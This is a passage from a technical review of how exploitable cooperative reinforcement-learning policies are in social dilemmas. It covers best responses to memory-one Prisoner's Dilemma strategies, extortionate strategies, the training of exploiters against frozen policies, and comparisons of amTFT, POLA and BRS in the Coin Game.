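For all four strategies, the always-defect partner also inflicts the worst-case loss. Solving the Bellman equations with the partner's reward set to minus the strategy's own payoff confirms this. It does not hold for every strategy, such as one that defects only after its partner has defected five times in a row. Once that strategy has started defecting, a hostile partner can cooperate for one round, which gives the strategy 5 points, and then defect for five rounds while the strategy cooperates and earns nothing. The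 strategy gets 5 points over the six rounds, compared with 6 from continued mutual defection.

For win-stay-lose-shift, the gain may also be a poor guide to the loss. For any discount factor γ, the gain is 2(1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, while the loss stays near 2.5. Without discounting, a partner that always defects averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points a round, the same as it would get by cooperating. Both are then best responses, so the best-response loss is 0 if the partner cooperates and 2.5 if it always defects.

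This near-tie comes from the payoffs. Against win-stay-lose-shift, constant defection yields T and P in turn, while cooperation yields R each time, and T + P equals 2R with the usual numbers. With Leibo and colleagues' temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, a constant defector's return against win-stay-lose-shift is 2.53, so cooperation is the best response and the best-response loss falls from 2.51 to 0. The strategy hasn't changed, so a claim that a policy is or isn't exploitable holds only for particular payoffs and a particular discount factor.

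Lee and colleagues measure exploitability as the return of a newly trained exploiter minus the return tit-for-tat gets against the same learning rule. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their final rule scores 0.078. This score measures only the exploiter's gain, so a low value doesn't rule out a large loss for the exploited player. Against win-stay-lose-shift, an exploiter gains about half as much, but win-stay-lose-shift loses 2.51.

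### Best responses to memory-one strategies

Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift are all memory-one strategies, in which each move depends only on the outcome of the previous round. Four probabilities describe such a strategy: those of cooperating after mutual cooperation, after cooperating alone, after defecting alone, and after mutual defection. In that order, tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and win-stay-lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1).

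Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a partner with a longer memory has no advantage over a memory-one strategy, which remembers only the previous round. For each outcome of that round, the partner's behaviour can be averaged over all the older histories that could have come before it to give a memory-one strategy. If the partner played this strategy instead, the four outcomes would occur in the same proportions and the scores would be the same, because the other player cannot react to anything older than one round. *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019) uses this result to consider only memory-one partners when working out which pairs of payoffs a memory-one strategy allows.

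Press and Dyson's proof concerns long-run average scores in an indefinitely repeated game. The same conclusion holds with discounting, because the decision problem's state is the outcome of the last round, and a discounted problem with finitely many states always has a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on the state.

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, reach a similar result for average scores. If all four of the tested strategy's probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, some deterministic memory-one strategy is a best response to it. This is because the partner's score either never rises or never falls as any one of its own probabilities increases, so the partner can always move that probability to 0 or 1 without lowering its score. Of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, Wang and Lin leave out one that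 only repeats its opening move and merge those that always earn the same score, which leaves eleven formulas to compare.

Their theorem doesn't directly cover tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. Without randomness, the long-run average score can depend on the first move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each per round if both open with cooperation, but if one opens with defection, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 each. Discounting with a fixed first move avoids the problem.

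Wang and Lin also prove that always defecting is the best response to any strategy that is never more likely to cooperate after a round that went better for it. This includes strategies that ignore the last round, such as a random player. The best response to a strategy that remembers k rounds needs at most k rounds of memory, but the decision problem grows from 4 states for one round to 16 for two. Because 16 states allow 65,536 deterministic policies, Wang and Lin use a standard algorithm for decision problems instead of comparing every policy.

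These results leave open whether a partner that improves step by step will find the best response. Press and Dyson simulated partners that made small changes to raise their own score against one particular kind of strategy, and none got stuck. Wang and Lin infer from their theorem that this holds in general. That doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because a function can rise or fall steadily in each variable when the others are fixed and still have two peaks. For example, with x and y between 0 and 1, the function xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)/2 has one peak where both are 1 and a lower one where both are 0. Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, write the partner's score as a ratio of two quadratic expressions in its four probabilities. They find that this function is not concave, which they take as a sign of several local optima.

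### When extra memory does help

Press and Dyson's result depends on the game having no known end. If both players know that there are ten rounds, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points instead of the 30 from cooperating in every round. The player using this response needs to know which round it is, but doesn't need to remember the opponent's older moves.

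The result also assumes that the partner faces a single strategy. Glynatsi and Knight considered a player that has to use the same strategy against two randomly generated memory-one opponents. They compared the best memory-one strategy they could find with an optimised strategy called Gambler, whose choices depend on the opponent's first two moves and on both players' last moves. In 152 trials Gambler never did worse and often did better, probably because the opponent's opening moves help it tell which of the two it is playing. Wang and Lin show that with several opponents, a deterministic best response may not exist.

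This matters for testing because an exploiter trained against several frozen policies, such as copies trained from different random starting points, could benefit from a longer memory even if each policy looked back only one round. An exploiter trained against just one policy needs only enough memory to know that policy's state. For amTFT, the state includes the running total of its partner's gains from cheating, which the partner would have to work out from past play.

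Variety among opponents can also change how strategies rank. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of computer tournaments with 195 strategies because earlier conclusions had often come from a small and somewhat arbitrary selection of opponents. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports that reinforcement learning found a strategy with a two-round memory that outperformed a wide range of others.

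### Extortion

The best response to a memory-one strategy is sometimes to cooperate even though the strategy takes more than its share. Press and Dyson discovered a family of such strategies, which they call zero-determinant strategies. A player using one can force a straight-line relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the partner does. Extortionate strategies are the members of the family that fix the players' surpluses over mutual defection in an unequal ratio:

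s₁ − 1 = χ (s₂ − 1)

s₁ is the extortioner's average score, s₂ is its partner's, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. When χ = 1, the scores must be equal, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that enforces this. When χ is greater than 1, the partner can raise its own score by cooperating more, but each point it gains gives the extortioner χ points.

An example with χ = 3 is the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73. By the definitions used for cooperative policies, the exploiter's gain is therefore 0 and the best-response loss is −0.73. These figures are better than tit-for-tat's. But when two copies of the strategy play each other, each forces its own surplus to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Both then end up with 1 point a round, as if they had always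 defected.

A strategy can be extortionate without being zero-determinant. Wang and Lin give the example (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), which lies outside Press and Dyson's extortionate class. The best response to it is also to always cooperate, which earns the partner 2.00 and the strategy 3.67.

Zero-determinant strategies can also produce many more tied best responses than win-stay-lose-shift does. Some of them fix the partner's average score at a chosen number between 1 and 3. For example, Press and Dyson's formulas give the strategy (1, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3), which holds the partner's average at 3 however the partner plays. Every partner is then a best response, and the exploiter's gain is 0. But the strategy earns 3 with a partner that cooperates and 0.5 with one that always defects, so its best-response loss could be anything from 0 to 2.5.

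Freezing an extortionate policy gives it an advantage, because an exploiter trained against it is in the position of what Press and Dyson call an "evolutionary" partner, which only adjusts its play to raise its own score. A partner that recognises that the extortioner might change its strategy too can refuse to cooperate, hurting both players, in the hope of a fairer deal. Against a fixed strategy, refusing only lowers the partner's score. In Press and Dyson's simulations with χ = 5, partners that adjusted their play to raise their score ended up cooperating fully in every run, scoring 1.59 points a round to the extortioner's 3.94.

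People may also give in to extortion. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer strategies. When the game was long enough and the volunteers knew they were playing a computer, extortionate strategies did better than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate strategies averaged above the mutual-cooperation score.

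## How an exploiter is trained against a frozen policy

The Bellman equations gave exact best responses in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because each strategy had only a few states. A neural network playing the Coin Game passes through far too many states to list, so researchers train an exploiter instead and treat what it learns as an approximate best response.

### The procedure

```
freeze the parameters of the tested policy π
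for each seat that the exploiter can take:
    put π in the other seat, as part of the environment
    for each of several random starting points:
        create a new exploiter ρ
        until the training budget runs out:
            play episodes of ρ against π
            update ρ to raise its chosen reward, leaving π unchanged
        switch off ρ's learning and exploration
        play fresh episodes and average u₁ and u₂
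report u₁ and u₂ for every run, beside R₁ and u₂(π, κ)
```

The frozen policy should act as it would in ordinary play. If it normally samples its actions, it should keep doing so, because always taking the most probable action would make it a different policy with a different best response. It also keeps its memory within an episode and resets it between episodes.

A small program makes the tested policy π part of the exploiter's environment. It takes the exploiter's action, looks up π's action, passes both to the game, and returns the exploiter's next observation and reward. With more than two players, copies of π can fill the remaining seats. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the three-player version, one exploiter learned while two copies of Solly stayed fixed.

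Each seat needs its own exploiter because a policy can be weak in only one seat. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, fixes the tested policy on one side of the screen, trains an exploiter on the other, and reports results for each side separately. Dewey and colleagues found no material difference between Solly's three seats. The Coin Game has the same rules for both colours, but a network that has only played red may be easy to exploit when it plays blue.

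Returns from training are a poor measure of an exploiter's strength because it is still experimenting. The Liar's Poker exploiters made a random move 10% of the time even at the end of training. Dewey and colleagues turned off the random moves for evaluation, played 1,000 rounds after every 5,000 training steps, and averaged the last ten evaluations. Reporting the best of the ten would have inflated the result. If ten versions of an exploiter are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.1, the highest score will on average be about 0.15 too high. Researchers who want to use the best version can avoid this bias by choosing it on one set of episodes and measuring it on another.

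Dewey and colleagues could report only the exploiter's reward because Liar's Poker is zero-sum, but a test in a social dilemma has to measure both the exploiter's return and the frozen policy's.

### Choosing the exploiter's reward

Besides u₂ for a self-interested partner and −u₁ for the worst case, researchers can reward the exploiter with a mixture of the two. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a formula from psychology to give agents different attitudes to other players. With two players, an agent's modified reward is

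r₂ cos θ + r₁ sin θ

where r₂ is its own reward, r₁ is the other player's, and θ is an angle that sets the attitude. At 0° the agent is selfish, and at 45° it weights both players equally. At −45° it maximises its margin over the other player, and at −90° it only tries to reduce the other player's reward.

The same formula could set an exploiter's reward, but the tested policy's loss would not change smoothly with the angle. In the earlier one-round example where the partner could also spoil or sabotage, the partner's best choice at any angle between 0° and about −63° is to steal and spoil, and the tested policy loses 5 points. Below −63° the best choice is sabotage, and the loss is 8. A loss measured with a mixed reward therefore means little unless the researchers also report the mixture.

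The discount factor γ is also part of the reward, although programmers often treat it as a setting to tune for faster learning. With γ = 0.96, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate. An exploiter trained with γ = 0.6 would learn to alternate between defection and cooperation. Evaluated at 0.96, it would earn 2.55 instead of 3, for a gain of −0.45. A negative gain is a sign that something went wrong in training.

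Many learning algorithms also add a small bonus for unpredictable play, which keeps the agent exploring. The bonus should not count towards the reported returns.

### Why the tested policy has to be frozen

From the exploiter's side, the tested policy's behaviour is part of the rules of the game. Let P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the tested policy plays a₁ and the exploiter plays a₂. If π chooses its action from the current state, the exploiter faces the probabilities

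P̃(s′ | s, a₂) = Σ π(a₁ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over the tested policy's actions. The exploiter's expected reward is an average of the same kind. If π never changes, neither does P̃, and the exploiter has a stationary Markov decision process, like the one solved for win-stay-lose-shift. If π were also learning, P̃ would shift during training, and an action that paid well early on might pay badly later.

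A frozen policy's reactions, such as tit-for-tat's retaliation, count as fixed rules of the game that the exploiter can learn.

Freezing the policy also makes the exploiter's learning problem smaller. Dewey and colleagues gave their exploiters a network with three layers of 64 units. To check that this was enough, they trained one with layers four times as wide, and it did not score higher.

Lee and colleagues tested an agent that updates its policy after every match, so they froze its update rule and let the policy keep changing. Each exploiter episode was a "lifetime" of 100 matches, so the exploiter could learn to influence how the tested agent's policy developed.

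### Why the exploiter needs memory

The formula for P̃ assumes that π chooses its action from the current state of the game. Policies for social dilemmas often have recurrent memory, a set of numbers that the network updates at every step. The tested policy's next action then depends on both the game's current state and this memory, which the exploiter can't see. The problem is still stationary but only partially observed, so the exploiter has to infer the memory from what has happened so far.

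Tit-for-two-tats shows how much this matters. Its best response defects every other round and gains 1.02. Suppose that the exploiter cannot remember even its own last move. All it can do is defect with the same probability p in every round, which earns

3 + 2p − 0.9216(3p² + p³)

with γ = 0.96. The best value of p is about 0.31, and the return is 3.33. The measured gain is 0.33, about a third of the true figure, and the measured loss is 0.79 instead of 1.53. If the exploiter also has to be deterministic, it can only cooperate always or defect always. Always defecting earns 1.31, so it cooperates, and the test reports that nobody can exploit tit-for-two-tats.

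Researchers usually give the exploiter recurrent memory. In the Coin Game, Aghajohari and colleagues used the same recurrent architecture for the tested agent and the exploiter. Lee and colleagues trained two exploiters for each version of their agent, one recurrent and one without memory.

Researchers can also give the exploiter information it would otherwise have to infer. Lee and colleagues gave their recurrent exploiter the tested agent's action probabilities for 16 fixed observations. This makes learning easier. But if the tested policy sees parts of the map that the exploiter does not, its memory may contain information that no real partner would have, and an exploiter that reads this memory could earn more than a best response. When both players see the whole board, a partner with a copy of the network could usually reconstruct the memory from past play, so the problem doesn't arise.

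### Learning, search and evolution

The methods differ mainly in how much access they need to the tested policy and the game.

| Method | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free learning | Ability to play against the policy | May never stumble on a rare exploit |
| Tree search | Copy of the policy and a game simulator that can restart from any state | Misses payoffs beyond its search depth |
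| Search with learning | The same, plus training | Expensive |
| Evolution strategies | Total return of each episode | Practical mainly for small networks |
| One network for many policies | A varied set of policies to train on | Unreliable for unfamiliar policies |

Model-free methods learn only from play. Most are actor-critic methods, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another predicts the return. Training makes an action more likely when the return exceeds the prediction. A3C runs many copies of the game in parallel, IMPALA separates the machines that play from the one that learns, and PPO limits how far a single update can change the policy. *FightLadder* trains its exploiters with PPO until they stop improving. None of these methods requires access to the tested policy's internals, so they also work when researchers can only play against it.

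Trained exploiters can miss a policy's weaknesses because they don't explore enough. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Diplomacy, a board game in which players give orders to all their units at once. France's position is strong unless Austria plays one of exactly two actions, and a random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries. Social dilemmas have a subtler version of the problem. Against a policy that punishes theft, the best plan may be to cooperate until near the end of the game and then steal. An exploiter that tries stealing early in the game is punished, and may settle on cooperation before it ever tries stealing late.

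The exploiter's starting point also affects training. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a new Learner learned slowly against a fully trained defector because the defector grabbed the coins so quickly. One solution is to start the exploiter as a copy of the tested policy, as *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) does, so that it already knows how to play. In a social dilemma, however, a copy of a cooperative policy starts out cooperating, and it may never stop if the tested policy punishes small thefts. Some runs should therefore start from a selfish policy or from scratch.

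Tree search needs no training. Before each move, it simulates many continuations of the game, using a copy of the tested policy as the other player, and picks the action with the best average result. Aghajohari and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations instead of listing them all, to approximate the best response in the Coin Game. A full search would be impossible there because 50 steps with four possible moves each give about 10³⁰ action sequences.

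An exploiter has only 64 possible move sequences in the six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and Aghajohari and colleagues searched every branch. They sampled the tested policy's moves as the tree grew and chose the path with the highest return. This works well for a deterministic policy like tit-for-tat but can mislead when the policy is random. For example, if two rounds remain and the tested policy cooperates with probability one half whatever happens, defecting twice is best. But the tested policy's last move is sampled separately on each branch, and in a quarter of cases it is cooperation after the searcher cooperates and defection after the searcher defects. With the usual payoffs, cooperating now then looks better by at least 2 points, so the searcher wrongly cooperates. Averaging many samples at each branch fixes the problem.

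Search results also depend on how the search values the positions where it stops. Lisý and Bowling's method looks one action ahead and relies on a hand-written estimate for the rest of the poker hand. Timbers and colleagues point out that it sometimes did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also make large bets. With an exact search, adding options could never make the result worse.

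Some exploiters respond to only a few moves sampled from the frozen policy. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) uses such an exploiter and warns that a policy can score well against it without being strong. For example, a policy could have all the players follow moves agreed in advance and unite against anyone who deviates.

Tree search is hard to use when the tested agent also searches, because every simulated step would start another search. Aghajohari and colleagues could not run their tree search against itself because the simulations would never end. The equilibrium-search paper on Diplomacy avoided a related problem by training an ordinary network to imitate its search-based agent and then training the exploiter against the imitation. This measures how exploitable the imitation is, and the original agent may have different weaknesses.

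### Search combined with learning

Timbers and colleagues designed their method, approximate best response, for two-player zero-sum games. It combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that learns which moves are promising and how good each position is. At each decision, the exploiter goes through these steps:

1. It samples a complete state of the game that fits what it has observed. In poker, this means guessing the other player's cards.
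2. It plays forward from that state. The network and the results so far guide its own moves, and the tested policy's actual probabilities determine the other player's.
3. When it reaches a position it has not examined before, it takes the network's estimate of the position's value. If the game ends first, it uses the real result.
4. It adds this value to the running average of every position on the path.

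In the hidden-information games, the exploiter runs 800 simulations before each move, then chooses a move according to how often it tried each one. Training teaches the network to predict these frequencies and the final result of the game, so later searches start from better guesses. Of the settings that Timbers and colleagues varied, the number of simulations had by far the largest effect.

The first step samples hidden states using Bayes' rule and the tested policy's own action probabilities. If a poker program raises mostly with strong hands, most of the hands the exploiter samples after a raise will be strong. Timbers and colleagues deliberately don't let the search use the real cards, because the exploiter would then act on information a best response cannot have. The method must compute the exact probability of every possible hidden state, so it only works in games with few enough of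 them to store.

For chess and Go, one exploiter was trained against a version of AlphaZero, a program that searches before each move. The exploiter simulated its opponent with only AlphaZero's raw network, which is much faster, but played its actual games against the full program. The simulated opponent therefore differed slightly from the real one, but the exploiter's results were still measured against the agent that researchers want to test, rather than an imitation of it.

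The method takes a lot of compute. The experiments used 64 of Google's machine-learning chips to play games and 4 to learn from them, for one day. In Leduc poker, a very small game, the approximation took 150 seconds, while computing an exact best response takes 30 microseconds. Timbers and colleagues recommend the exact calculation wherever it is possible. Their exploiter can also fail to learn anything if it never wins a game, as happened against the better-trained chess agents.

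In a version for social dilemmas, the search would have to maximise the exploiter's own return instead of minimising the tested policy's. The network would also have to predict the exploiter's remaining return instead of a final win or loss, because rewards arrive throughout an episode.

### Evolution strategies and shared networks

An evolution strategy treats the exploiter's parameters as a list of numbers, w, and tries small random changes to all of them at once. If F(w) is the exploiter's average return, each update moves w in the direction

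Σ [F(w + σe) − F(w − σe)] e

where e is a random direction, σ is the size of the change, and the sum runs over all the directions tried. Lee and colleagues used 64 directions in each of 150 updates and tested each one on 32 lifetimes, for at least 307,200 lifetimes. They reused the same random draws across directions, so that differences in return came from the parameters and not from luck.

An evolution strategy uses only total returns, so it doesn't need to work out which action caused a reward many steps later. This suits exploits in which the exploiter gives something up early to gain something much later. But the method finds nothing if none of its small changes to the exploiter's parameters affects the return, and its gradient estimate becomes noisier as the network grows. The exploiters for the matrix games had only 1,605 parameters. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues trained the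 recurrent exploiter with an evolution strategy and the memoryless one with PPO, so if one method missed an exploit, the other might still find it.

All these exploiters are trained from scratch for every tested policy. Aghajohari and colleagues instead trained one network, the "detective", against many policies and gave it information about how the current policy behaves in short simulated continuations of the game, so it can respond to a new policy without further training. This is useful when the tested policy changes constantly during its own training, but for a single frozen policy a dedicated exploiter should be more accurate.

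### Tests that resemble exploiter training

A scripted defector needs no training. In the Coin Game tests by Aghajohari and colleagues, the always-defect partner takes the shortest path to the coin against every policy, regardless of the coin's colour.

A scripted defector is a useful check on a trained one. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trains agents to contest a free-rider's claims, even though contesting wastes part of what they fight over. It measures exploitability with a trained defector, but reports that a defector scripted to claim every time extracts more when contests are very wasteful. The paper describes the trained defector as one the agents can deter. A true best response could also have claimed every time, so the trained defector seems to have backed off too soon.

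Unlike training an exploiter against a frozen policy, training two selfish learners together doesn't measure how exploitable any particular policy is, because both policies change during training. Aghajohari and colleagues report that two such learners end up always defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which is evidence about the learning algorithm.

The same confusion can arise when only one agent learns. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests "exploitability" by training its agent in the Coin Game against a partner that always defects. The agent learns to always defect too, and the paper concludes that it resists exploitation. This is the reverse of exploiter training, because the partner is fixed and the tested agent adapts. The result shows that the agent can learn to protect itself if it has time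 to train against a defector, but not how much the cooperative policy it had learned earlier would lose if that policy were frozen.

The "best-response agent" of Madhushani and colleagues is the easiest to confuse with an exploiter, because it is trained in almost the same way. They first trained a set of agents with different values of θ. For the two-player games the angles were −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, which range from mildly competitive to strongly prosocial. They froze these agents and trained a new, selfish agent against them for 10⁹ frames, with a partner drawn from the set in each episode. But they wanted an agent that could cope with unfamiliar partners, so they froze the new agent too and tested it against the held-out partners in *Melting Pot 2.0*, such as a tit-for-tat player and one that cooperates three times and then always defects.

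The agent's learned behavior depended on the partners in the set. In Stag Hunt, where cooperation gives the highest reward but only if the partner cooperates too, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it always defected, because the frozen partners had learned to cooperate or defect unconditionally, and defection is the best response to both. The agent scored 0.74 against the held-out partners, on a scale where 1 is the best score of any agent tested and 0 the worst. Agents trained selfishly from the start scored 0.75.

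Madhushani and colleagues also trained real exploiters, one for each group of held-out partners, but used them to estimate the highest score any agent could reach, not to measure how much the partners lost. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the exploiters scored 1.00, but in Chicken they averaged 0.96 over ten test scenarios, so some other agent must have done better in at least one. Unless this was chance variation, at least one exploiter was not a best response to the partners it had trained against.

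## Losses to random, selfish and trained partners in sequential social dilemmas

Published tests of cooperative policies use random partners, hand-scripted partners, selfish partners trained to maximise their own reward before meeting the tested policy, and exploiters. A policy can do well with one type of partner and badly with another, and in one comparison changing the partner reverses the ranking of two policies.

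Most of the experiments use the Coin Game, but in different versions. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a 5×5 board. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017) uses an 8×8 board, so the two sets of payoffs are not directly comparable. Aghajohari and colleagues used a 3×3 board and games of 50 steps. Lee and colleagues also used a 3×3 board, but it holds two coins at once, its edges wrap around, and the game lasts 16 steps, the last of which gives no reward.

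Mutual cooperation earns each player 68 points in the version of the Coin Game used by Lerer and Peysakhovich and 0.34 in the one used by Aghajohari and colleagues. In both, a player gains 1 point for taking a coin, and the coin's owner loses 2 if the other player takes it, so losses can be roughly compared by dividing them by the mutual-cooperation return. An unconditional cooperator that meets a defector loses 182% of that return in the first version and 191% in the second.

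### How approximate Markov tit-for-tat decides when to punish

amTFT keeps a running total, W, of what its partner has gained by cheating. Each step adds this amount to the total:

d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, c)

Here s is the state, a is the action the partner took, and c is the action the cooperative policy would have taken in the partner's place. Q is the partner's expected return after a given action if both players cooperate from then on. A neural network could estimate Q with less computation than simulated games require, but any bias in its estimates would accumulate from step to step. Cooperative agents also never take each other's coins, so their games would provide no training data on theft.

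When W passes a threshold T, amTFT defects for enough turns to reduce the partner's payoff by more than αW, where α > 1, and resets W to zero.

For an idealised version with exact values and no threshold, Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner does best by cooperating whenever amTFT is cooperating. The proof assumes that the partner can do no better than defect during a punishment. It also requires that, in every state,

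V(both cooperate) − V(both defect) > d*/δ

where each V is the partner's return if the two players go on that way indefinitely, d* is the most a partner can gain from a single deviation, and δ is the discount factor. The division by δ is there because punishment starts one step after the deviation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, d* is 2 and the left side is 2/(1 − δ), so the condition holds whenever δ is above one half. Tit-for-tat needs a δ of at least two thirds, because it answers one defection with only one round of punishment. With δ = 0.6, deterring a defection takes three rounds.

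The version that plays the Coin Game has a threshold and estimates its values, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### amTFT against a selfishly pre-trained partner

Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a Coin Game tournament with 1,000 games for each pairing of four strategies: amTFT, Grim, and the cooperative and defecting policies from their two kinds of self-play training. Grim defects for the rest of the game once its partner takes an action that Grim's own cooperative policy would not have chosen. The defecting policy was trained selfishly before the tournament and had never played against amTFT.

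Three scores summarise the results. S₁(X, Y) is the average return of strategy X when it plays Y, and S₂(X, Y) is the return of Y in the same game. C and D are the cooperative and defecting policies.

Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D)

SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X)

IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D)

| Strategy in the Coin Game | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
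| Defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Against the defector, amTFT averaged −14 points, 82 fewer than the 68 points of mutual cooperation. A policy that always defects would also have lost 66 of those points, because the partner never cooperates, so only 16 of the lost points come from amTFT's attempts at cooperation. The unconditional cooperator lost 124 points, 58 of them because of its own cooperation.

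IncentC is roughly the exploiter's gain with the sign reversed, measured with a single strategy, stealing every coin. The defector earned 109 points against the unconditional cooperator, 41 more than a cooperative partner did. Against amTFT it earned 32, while a cooperative partner earned 65. Stealing every coin is therefore worse than cooperating against amTFT, but a partner that stole occasionally and kept W below the threshold might do better. The tournament did not include such a partner.

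Grim has a perfect Safety score, but two Grim players average only 2 points. Unlike amTFT, Grim bases punishment on a partner's actions instead of the partner's gains, so it punishes a partner that takes an unusual route to its own coin.

### amTFT against an exploiter

The retraining test comes closer to measuring a best response. The selfish Learner in this test exploited an unconditionally cooperative Teacher but cooperated with amTFT. Both players earned more with an amTFT Teacher than with a defecting one, so amTFT was the better choice even for a developer who cared only about the Teacher's score.

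This is better evidence than the tournament because the Learner was free to find subtler ways of cheating. But Lerer and Peysakhovich show the outcome only as learning curves and don't give numbers for the Learner's gain or the Teacher's loss. A small gain from thefts below the threshold could be hard to see on a curve.

They also tested amTFT in a version of the video game Pong, where a player who scores earns 1 point and the other player loses 2, so the best joint plan is to hit the ball back and forth without scoring. They report a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5 for amTFT, but these figures do not match the full tournament results in the paper's appendix. There, amTFT scores −11 against the defector, while two defectors score −7 each, which makes Safety −4. A cooperator and a defector both score −4 against amTFT, which makes IncentC zero and gives a partner no reason to prefer cooperation.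 Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to retrain a partner in Pong as well, but the learning algorithm was unstable at the discount rate they needed, so there is no exploiter test to resolve the discrepancy.

The agent in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* doesn't consider the likely consequences of a partner's action. In the Coin Game, it avoided exploitation by selfish agents and cooperated with cooperators and copies of itself, about as well as amTFT-style agents did. Its theoretical guarantees hold only in the long run, so a partner might still gain by exploiting it early in a short game. Training an exploiter would be a good way to test this.

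### Two tests that rank the same policies in opposite orders

Aghajohari and colleagues compared two ways of training reciprocal agents for the Coin Game. POLA (proximal learning with opponent-learning awareness) trains an agent to anticipate a few steps of its partner's learning. Best Response Shaping (BRS) trains the agent against a network that approximates a best response. The researchers tested three BRS agents and six POLA agents, each trained from a different random starting point, with 32 games per pairing.

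The tested agent played with four partners: a copy of itself, a scripted defector, a scripted cooperator that takes only its own coins, and a Monte Carlo tree search exploiter, which plans instead of learning.

| Tested policy | Return against the scripted defector | Return against a copy of itself | What the tree search did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (scripted) | −0.31 | 0.34 | |
| BRS | −0.11 | 0.33 | Cooperated, and both earned about 0.34 |
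| POLA | −0.03 | 0.23 | Defected and earned more than by cooperating |

POLA is safer than BRS in the scripted test. It loses 0.37 relative to mutual cooperation, while BRS loses 0.45 and the unconditional cooperator loses 0.65. The tree search ranks BRS as safer than POLA, because a self-interested partner profits from cheating POLA but not BRS.

The two tests disagree because POLA and BRS forgive in different situations. Aghajohari and colleagues had POLA and BRS agents play each other and measured how often each type cooperated. They counted a turn as cooperative if the player did not take the other's coin.

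| Chance that the agent cooperates | POLA | BRS |
|---|---|---|
| In its opening turn | 56% | 99.6% |
| After its partner cooperated | 87% | 99% |
| After its partner defected | 14% | 26% |
| After it cooperated and its partner defected | 69% | 16% |

The last two rows together explain most of the reversal. The overall cooperation rate after a partner defects covers two cases, one where the agent had cooperated and one where it had also defected. POLA cooperates 69% of the time in the first case but only 14% across both cases, so it must cooperate less than 14% of the time after mutual defection. BRS cooperates only 16% of the time in the first case but 26% across both, so it must cooperate more than 26% of the time after mutual defection.

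A constant defector and the tested policy spend most of the game in mutual defection. BRS repeatedly tries to restore cooperation and loses coins each time, while POLA rarely tries and so loses less. An opportunistic partner's payoff depends more on how a cooperating player responds to theft, and POLA usually does not retaliate.

A rough calculation with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs suggests that a partner gains from a single defection against POLA but not against BRS. Defecting once against a cooperating player gains the partner 2 points immediately. The chance that POLA cooperates in the next round then drops from 87% to 69%, so a partner that goes back to cooperating loses about half a point. For BRS the chance drops from 99% to 16%, and the partner loses about 2.5 points. The always-defect partner never tries a single defection, which is also why it missed the weakness of tit-for-two-tats.

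BRS agents seldom defected first, so POLA's 69% is based on only 72 occasions, compared with 950 for the corresponding BRS figure. The percentages also come from play between POLA and BRS agents, and POLA may behave differently against a tree search.

POLA's six agents also differed widely, which its average score doesn't show. Two exploited other POLA agents and the unconditional cooperator, and could not cooperate with copies of themselves. The search did not outscore these two, but their games with it weren't cooperative. The other four cooperated with copies of themselves, but the search and other POLA agents exploited them. The two nearly selfish agents probably raise POLA's average score against the scripted defector and lower it in self-play. The search did not find unconditional cooperation to be the best response to any of the six.

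The evidence for POLA's weakness is stronger than the evidence for BRS's strength. If any partner earns more by defecting than by cooperating, the exploiter's gain is certainly above zero, whereas a search that settles on cooperation may have missed a profitable deviation. The BRS agents had trained against a neural network rather than a tree search, which supports their result because they could not have adapted to the search's particular behaviour.

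### Reciprocal Q-augmentation and a learning partner

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, test an agent that never sees its partner's rewards. Reciprocal Q-augmentation (RQA) trains a model that predicts how the partner will respond to each of the agent's own actions. The agent then uses its own value function twice, the second time as if it were sitting in the partner's seat:

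Qᶜ(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + α Q(s, b̂, a)

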